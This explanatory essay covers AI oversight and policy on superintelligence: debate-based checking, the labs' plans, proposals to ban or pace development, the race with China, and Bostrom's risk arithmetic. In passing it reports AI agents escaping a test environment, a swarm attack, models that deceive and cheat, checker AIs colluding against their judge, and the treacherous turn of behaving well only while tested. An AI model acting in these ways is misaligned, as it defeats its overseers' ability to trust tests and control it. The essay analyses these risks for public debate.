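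Andrew Sutherland (2026) states in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that he ran his checks with Claude Code, so a version of the model that helped write the proof also helped test it. This would be worrying if his were the only checks, but he ran standard programs, and dozens of other people got the same compiled result.

Outside mathematics, people can test a checker whose work they couldn't do themselves by planting errors for it to find, much as Anthropic tested its automated check on agents' commands. But people can only plant errors they have thought of, so a good score is weak evidence that the checker would catch a kind of error that only a much cleverer system could devise.

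Another reply is that the checker doesn't have to be trustworthy if it has a reason to expose the other system. Geoffrey Irving, who helped propose debate, gave an example in a June 2026 interview with Tom Reed for the 80,000 Hours podcast. As US Senate majority leader, Lyndon Johnson could choose when to call a vote, so he watched the chamber and called one when enough of his opponents had left. Irving said that a rival with the same skill could have pointed out the trick, and everyone would have agreed to change the rule. They could have understood the complaint without being able to outwit Johnson themselves.

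This depends on the rival wanting to expose the trick. Two AI systems with similar training might share a goal, which would give them a reason to cooperate against the judge. They might also share a blind spot, in which case neither would notice the fault.

### Irving on the companies' plans

Irving has worked on AI safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and was chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute. He told Reed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have broadly similar plans for superintelligence. The plans are to train a model to have a good character, have models help to supervise themselves as they grow stronger (known as scalable oversight), and monitor them closely for bad behaviour. Irving thinks this combination could work, but he doesn't think anyone has a strong argument that it will.

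He expects what he calls a phase shift when models go from human level to superintelligence. All the companies' evidence comes from models that are still below human level in important respects, so it may not apply after that shift. He described Sparrow, a DeepMind model from about 2022, which its developers had trained to answer factual questions without saying anything racist. When they also trained it to write poetry, it still answered questions politely but would write horrible racist poems.

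Irving said that he and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, had disagreed about this since around 2018. By his account, Amodei thought that if developers trained a model on good behaviour and then made it larger, the good behaviour would carry over to new situations. Irving accepts that it may carry over better as models improve, but he doesn't want people to count on it.

Sparrow was a weak model by today's standards, and its developers could see the fault and correct it. Its poems show that good behaviour can fail to carry over, but they don't show that this will happen in a superintelligence. Irving is short of evidence about superintelligence for the same reason the companies are. He also co-founded Resolution, a nonprofit that works on alternatives, so he has some interest in finding the present plans inadequate. But the companies are proposing to build a superintelligence,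 so it is reasonable to expect a stronger argument from them than from him.

Resolution hopes to improve oversight with mathematical models and small experiments that imitate the problems of supervising a system smarter than its supervisors. Irving doesn't expect this to produce a complete proof of safety. A result showing that one family of training methods must fail would still be useful, because developers would know to abandon those methods before trying them on a system they could not correct.

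## If oversight cannot keep up, should development slow, stop or go on?

No method of oversight has yet proved reliable enough for AI far more capable than its overseers, and developers may build such AI before a reliable method exists. Some politicians want to ban superintelligence for that reason. Many people inside the AI companies want to slow down, while the Trump administration wants to keep going. Nick Bostrom's earlier warnings underlie much of the case for restraint, but in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) he argued that people alive today might gain from accepting a very high risk.

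### Banning superintelligence

The main advantage of a ban is that people can lift it later, but they may not be able to undo a superintelligence. The progressive news site Common Dreams reports that Bernie Sanders, the senator behind the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, cited the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent. Sanders asked whether people shouldn't do everything in their power to prevent that. The campaign group ControlAI also wants a ban.

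Supporters of a ban see the weakness of human oversight as a reason not to build more powerful AI. A ban would still require inspectors, but they would monitor developers and data centres, which is a more familiar job than judging the goals of a machine smarter than they are.

A ban in one country doesn't bind the others, so the work might move to less careful developers. Will Fithian, a statistics professor at Berkeley, wants companies to stop training new frontier models immediately and the United States to negotiate a deal with China. If each side could check on the other, a treaty would address the risk of the work moving elsewhere, but it would also make the ban harder to lift. Bostrom points out that if a ban were strictly enforced worldwide, AI development couldn't continue anywhere, so a temporary ban might become permanent even if it was a mistake.

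In the libertarian magazine Reason, Del Schlangen objects that the Sanders bill would outlaw AI already in use. The bill would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of six "precursor" traits, including the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. When the sponsors announced the bill, they said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". By their own description, today's leading models would be illegal. The criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

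Schlangen is right about the wording, but Congress could change it without giving up the ban. It could, for example, prohibit only systems that speed up AI research by more than a set amount. Such a limit would be difficult to apply because the speedup is hard to measure. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled, but gave a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Greg Casar, the bill's sponsor in the House, now also wants a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, and thinks some Republicans might support it. The present bill uses that term once without defining it, but a bill only about recursive self-improvement would need a definition.

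Schlangen also objects that the bill would punish systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. That would be a good objection for most products, but it is weaker here because the case for a ban is that the first serious harm might leave people unable to respond.

### Slowing down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave two reasons for slowing down (Amodei, 2026). The first is that AI has begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and this could outpace people's ability to understand and control them. The second is the attack on Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a similar swarm of more capable agents with equally bad aims could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

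Amodei thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to show the faults that matter. He compares studying those models to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can study how that happens. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for safety work. He uses "pacing" to mean taking enough time to make each model safe and letting outside evaluators confirm it, while training and research continue.

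Whether this would give oversight time to catch up depends on what slows down. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who endorsed the idea, doubts that research will slow but thinks companies could withhold new abilities from the public. That would reduce misuse by customers, but it would not have prevented the July attack, which involved a model OpenAI had not released. A company could also keep using its unreleased models to build better ones.

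Employees of the AI companies had made a more modest request in July, in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". 1,224 of them signed it, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet because, they said, the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to do it deliberately (Fortune, 2026).

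Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why the employees turned to the government. Every company might prefer that they all slow down rather than all race. But each does better by racing, whatever the others do, so without an enforceable agreement they all race. The government can already hold back particular models. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. But both cases concerned access to finished models, and slowing research would take different tools.

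In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (November 2026) outlined a possible law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pace the most advanced AI generally. He still considers a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes developers can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

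Amodei also defends Anthropic's place at the front of the field. He thinks a leading company can pull its rivals towards better safety practices, though he concedes that being ahead speeds up the field. The blogger thezvi replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's example also encourages others to race towards superintelligence, and that its safety standards are still badly inadequate. Amodei himself says a company can set an example without leading, although he thinks the effect is weaker, and this makes it hard to use the example as a reason to lead.

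### A doubt from inside Meta

On 22 November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on X that superintelligence was arriving. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes much of the post. Wang thinks models are already intelligent enough to surpass people in every field and lack only specialised know-how, practical connections to other systems, and experiments. He finds it hard to imagine people keeping control of "fully unconstrained" self-improvement, or of a system a thousand times smarter and more capable than they are in every field. He also criticised colleagues who treat superintelligence as inevitable and ask only how to build it safely.

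Being unable to imagine control is not evidence that control is impossible. Wang's post is important because he runs one of the laboratories trying to build superintelligence and has strong commercial reasons to sound confident. His view also allows that self-improvement with limits, or a system only somewhat more capable than people, might still be controllable. Altman's proposal to limit capability relies on the same possibility.

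Fithian noted that Wang's post neither promised that Meta would slow down nor called for the government to intervene. Wang answered other critics by pointing to Meta's delay of its Muse model and to a call by Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, for all laboratories to devote most of their computing power to customers instead of self-improvement. Such a rule would slow the self-improvement loop that worries Wang and Amodei. It might also suit Meta, if Anthropic and OpenAI are as far ahead as many observers think.

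### Going on because of China

President Trump rejected a slowdown after Amodei's September essay, saying "Whoever wins AI wins," as the newsletter writer Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The argument is that if American developers slow down and Chinese ones don't, a rival government will have the first superintelligence and may have built it less carefully. Amodei accepts part of this argument. He wants to keep restricting exports of advanced chips to China so that China doesn't overtake the United States during a slowdown, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

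A calculation with invented numbers shows what the argument needs. Suppose a superintelligence built at full speed in the United States has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a slower one only 10 per cent. A Chinese one has a 30 per cent chance. If America races, China gets there first 10 per cent of the time, and the total risk is

0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 30% = 21%

If America slows down and China's chance of being first rises to 40 per cent, the total risk of catastrophe falls to 18 per cent, so slowing is still safer. Slowing becomes more dangerous than racing only when that chance exceeds 55 per cent. These figures count only catastrophes, and someone who also fears living under a Chinese superintelligence would accept more risk to avoid it. But someone who thinks, as Aguirre does, that nobody could control a superintelligence would not care much who built it.

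The size of the US lead over China therefore matters a great deal. Alberto thinks China is so far behind that the United States could slow down without losing its position. If he is right, the rivalry is a weak reason to refuse a short slowdown. If the lead is only a few months, Amodei's slowdown of a year or two would erase it, so it would need China's agreement.

An agreement looks difficult but possible. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety organisation in San Francisco, points out in the Common Dreams article that extinction would affect China too, and that people there also worry about it. The White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, although a hotline is much easier to agree on than a limit.

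### Bostrom's case for taking the risk

Bostrom's 2026 paper gives a different reason to go on, which would apply even if only one country could build superintelligence. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who might die in surgery but will die of the disease without it. About 170,000 people die every day from illness, ageing and other causes, and a superintelligence with good goals might prevent nearly all of these deaths.

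His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 more years to live. With it, he supposes, medicine could keep everyone's chance of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching increases life expectancy when

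(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

so x has to be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent. The threshold depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 per cent (1 − 40/60).

The calculation is consistent with Bostrom's earlier warnings, since it allows for a launch that kills everybody, and he accepts that the chance of this could be high. He differs from supporters of a ban in how much he thinks people lose by waiting. On this point, the 2026 paper is closer to his 2003 advice to build superintelligence carefully but soon than to the way others use his 2014 book.

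### What a delay costs

Few people propose never building superintelligence, so it is more useful to compare launching now with launching later. Waiting gives researchers time to reduce the risk, but some people die in the meantime. In Bostrom's model, people have an average of 40 years left to live, so 1 person in 40, or 2.5 per cent, dies each year.

The following is arithmetic on his figures. If the risk is 20 per cent today, each person has an 80 per cent chance of surviving an immediate launch. After a year's wait, 97.5 per cent of people are still alive to take the same gamble. If r is the risk by then, waiting pays when

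0.975 × (1 − r) > 0.80

which means that r has to be below about 18 per cent. A fall of two percentage points would justify the year. If the risk is only 5 per cent today, a year of safety work would have to roughly halve it. If the risk is below 2.5 per cent, a full year's delay can never pay, even if it removes the risk entirely.

Bostrom also derives the best length of delay when safety work removes a constant share of the remaining risk each year:

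t = (1/k) × ln[p × (m₀ + k) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk today, m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), m₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and k measures the speed of safety progress. If g is the share of risk removed each year, k is −ln(1 − g). When t comes out negative, the best time to launch is now. Putting numbers into the formula gives these delays:

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Risk today 5% | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% |
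|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 20% | None | 3.2 years | 7.3 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Long delays make sense when the risk is high and safety work progresses at a moderate pace. If progress is very fast, people don't need to wait long, and if it is very slow, they gain little by waiting. Bostrom tries several refinements, such as valuing distant years less or assuming that life would be better as well as longer, but these change how long the delay should be without changing this pattern.

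The 2.5 per cent figure is too high for short delays, however, because it assumes that a person's chance of dying is the same every year, whereas most people die old. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75 per cent of the world's population. At that rate, waiting a year is worthwhile if it cuts a 20 per cent risk to below 19.4 per cent. The case for a pause of a year or two is therefore stronger on Bostrom's own premises than it appears in his model, and Amodei's proposal would easily be justified if the time reduced the risk by as much as he hopes.

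How much people lose by waiting also varies. Someone with a one in ten chance of dying this year would need the risk from AI to fall from 20 to about 11 per cent before waiting became worthwhile, while a healthy 20-year-old would benefit from waiting for almost any reduction. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch. A policy that gives extra weight to the worst off would therefore tend to favour shorter delays.

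### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Bostrom advises developers to move quickly until they have a system capable of superintelligence, then pause briefly before putting it into general use. He expects safety research to go fastest just after they have the system, because researchers can then study it directly and use its abilities to help them. He imagines very rapid progress for weeks or months, then fast progress for about a year, then a slowdown as the easier problems run out.

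Suppose the risk is 20 per cent when the system is ready, and six months of tests and repairs halve it. At Bostrom's death rate, about 1.25 per cent of people would die during the wait, but the share who survive to benefit would rise from 80 to about 89 per cent. If another five years reduced the risk only from 10 to 8 per cent, that share would fall back to about 80 per cent, so a short pause at the right time can benefit more people than a long one.

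This plan relies heavily on human oversight at the moment when it may be weakest. The developers have to contain an extremely capable system while they study it, and OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment in July though they were far from superintelligent. In Bostrom's model of testing, a system with a 50 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe fails half of its tests. But a system that behaves well only because people are testing it would pass them all. Bostrom himself described this problem in his 2014 book, where he called it the treacherous turn. The paper also notes that developers lead one another by a few months at most, so a company that paused alone might not have time to finish this work.

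Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. If it comes too early and nothing happens, people may refuse to pause again when it would help. If it exempts national security, the work may move into secret military projects. If chips keep improving while AI development stands still, progress could be explosive once the pause ends. He prefers a pause in which the leading developer gives up some of its lead, since it needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. He doesn't claim that his analysis supports any particular policy.

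### Who counts, and who agreed?

The model counts only people who are already alive, so it leaves out the loss of future generations if everyone dies. Bostrom acknowledges this and leaves the wider question for later work. He also notes that his older paper, *Astronomical Waste* (2003), counted future generations and reached a very different conclusion, that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

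The 97 per cent figure falls sharply if the calculation also counts the value a person places on humanity's survival. Suppose that a woman values it as much as another 1,400 years of her own life, and that humanity would survive without superintelligence. Never launching is then worth 1,440 years to her, and a successful launch is worth 2,800, so the highest risk she should accept is 49 per cent. If she values humanity's survival ten times as much as that, it is below 9 per cent.

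The model also averages over people. In a footnote, Bostrom allows readers to treat the risk as the share of people who die instead of the chance that everyone does. On that reading, a launch certain to kill 96 per cent of the population would count as an improvement, though hardly anyone would accept it. This is because the other 4 per cent would live so long that average remaining life would rise from 40 years to 56.

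In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström gives the fullest reply to Bostrom. He credits Bostrom with shaping his views on AI but calls the case for acceleration abhorrent. He objects that Bostrom mostly measures how long and how well people live, when many people also care about what happens after they die. He thinks an ordinary person would find the offer of a thousand-year life absurd if it came with even a 1 per cent chance of an AI apocalypse. He also thinks Bostrom can't escape responsibility by calling the result one perspective among several, since policymakers may take it literally.

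Häggström's most important objection is that the paper never mentions consent. A patient chooses whether to have heart surgery, but a superintelligence would affect everyone at once. He admits that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a total ban, so he suggests requiring consent from at least a solid majority of the world's population.

Bostrom could reply that people who die during a delay didn't consent to the delay either. That is true, and voters would have to be told the risks of both delaying and going ahead. But it doesn't justify letting a few companies decide. The surgery comparison supports Häggström, because a surgeon who is sure that an operation is in the patient's interest still has to ask for consent.

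### How long would people stay in charge?

Suppose that in 2035 an AI system has passed every test for five years, and it requests permission to run a country's power grid and hospitals without human approval. Under Bostrom's model, the pause would have ended long before, because the overseers' job is to decide when to launch. Amodei wants development slow enough for safety work to keep up, which treats tight limits as temporary, until people have good reason to trust the systems. Altman and Wang would probably refuse the request, because they want human control to be permanent and oppose a handover to AI even if it goes well.

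Anyone who sees human oversight as temporary needs to say what evidence would justify ending it. Without an agreed standard, people may keep postponing the decision, which Bostrom compares to a swimmer who always means to get into the cold water but never today. Or a competitor may force the decision before there is enough evidence, which seems more likely at the moment. Permanent human control would avoid the need for a standard, but people would go on overruling a system that was usually right, and some of those decisions would lead to deaths.

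### Who would hold the controls?

A machine that always accepts correction obeys whoever is entitled to correct it, including someone who wants to seize power. Dictators have depended on soldiers and officials, who sometimes refuse orders. Obedient AI systems doing the same work would not refuse. So a rule that people must control AI protects the public only if it also limits what the people in control can do with it.

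Enforcing a ban or a pause raises the same problem. Bostrom warns that a strong enforcement agency could push the world in a totalitarian direction and that military exemptions could make a coup easier. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, quoted in Common Dreams, doesn't expect superintelligence and thinks the danger comes from the people who own the technology. AI can already help a government watch its citizens, so she could be right about the danger even if she is wrong about superintelligence.

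Zuckerberg wants to give everyone superintelligence instead. *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) quotes an August essay in which he rejected the view that AI's dangers make "an extreme concentration of power" necessary. Spreading the power would make it harder for one person to dominate the rest, but it would multiply the chances of misuse. If 1,000 people each had a system capable of causing a catastrophe, and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of using it that way in a given year, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year would be 63 per cent. And if everyone used superintelligence through Meta's data centres, Meta could still change it or switch it off.

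A better answer may be to separate the power to stop a system from the power to direct it. An agency that can halt an AI but can't give it orders has much less power to abuse, although it could still threaten to shut down a service that hospitals depend on. Several bodies could share the power to stop a system. Giella reports that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has launched a plan that includes a way to shut down rogue agents, and a federal law might give Washington a similar power.

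Suppose any one of three bodies could stop a system, but all three had to agree before anyone changed its goals. If each had an independent 5 per cent chance of falling into the wrong hands, the chance of all three doing so would be 1 in 8,000. But there would be about a 14 per cent chance that at least one did, and it could halt a useful system for bad reasons. The 1 in 8,000 figure also depends on the bodies being independent. If one president appointed the heads of all three, the chance of losing all three could be close to 5 per cent.
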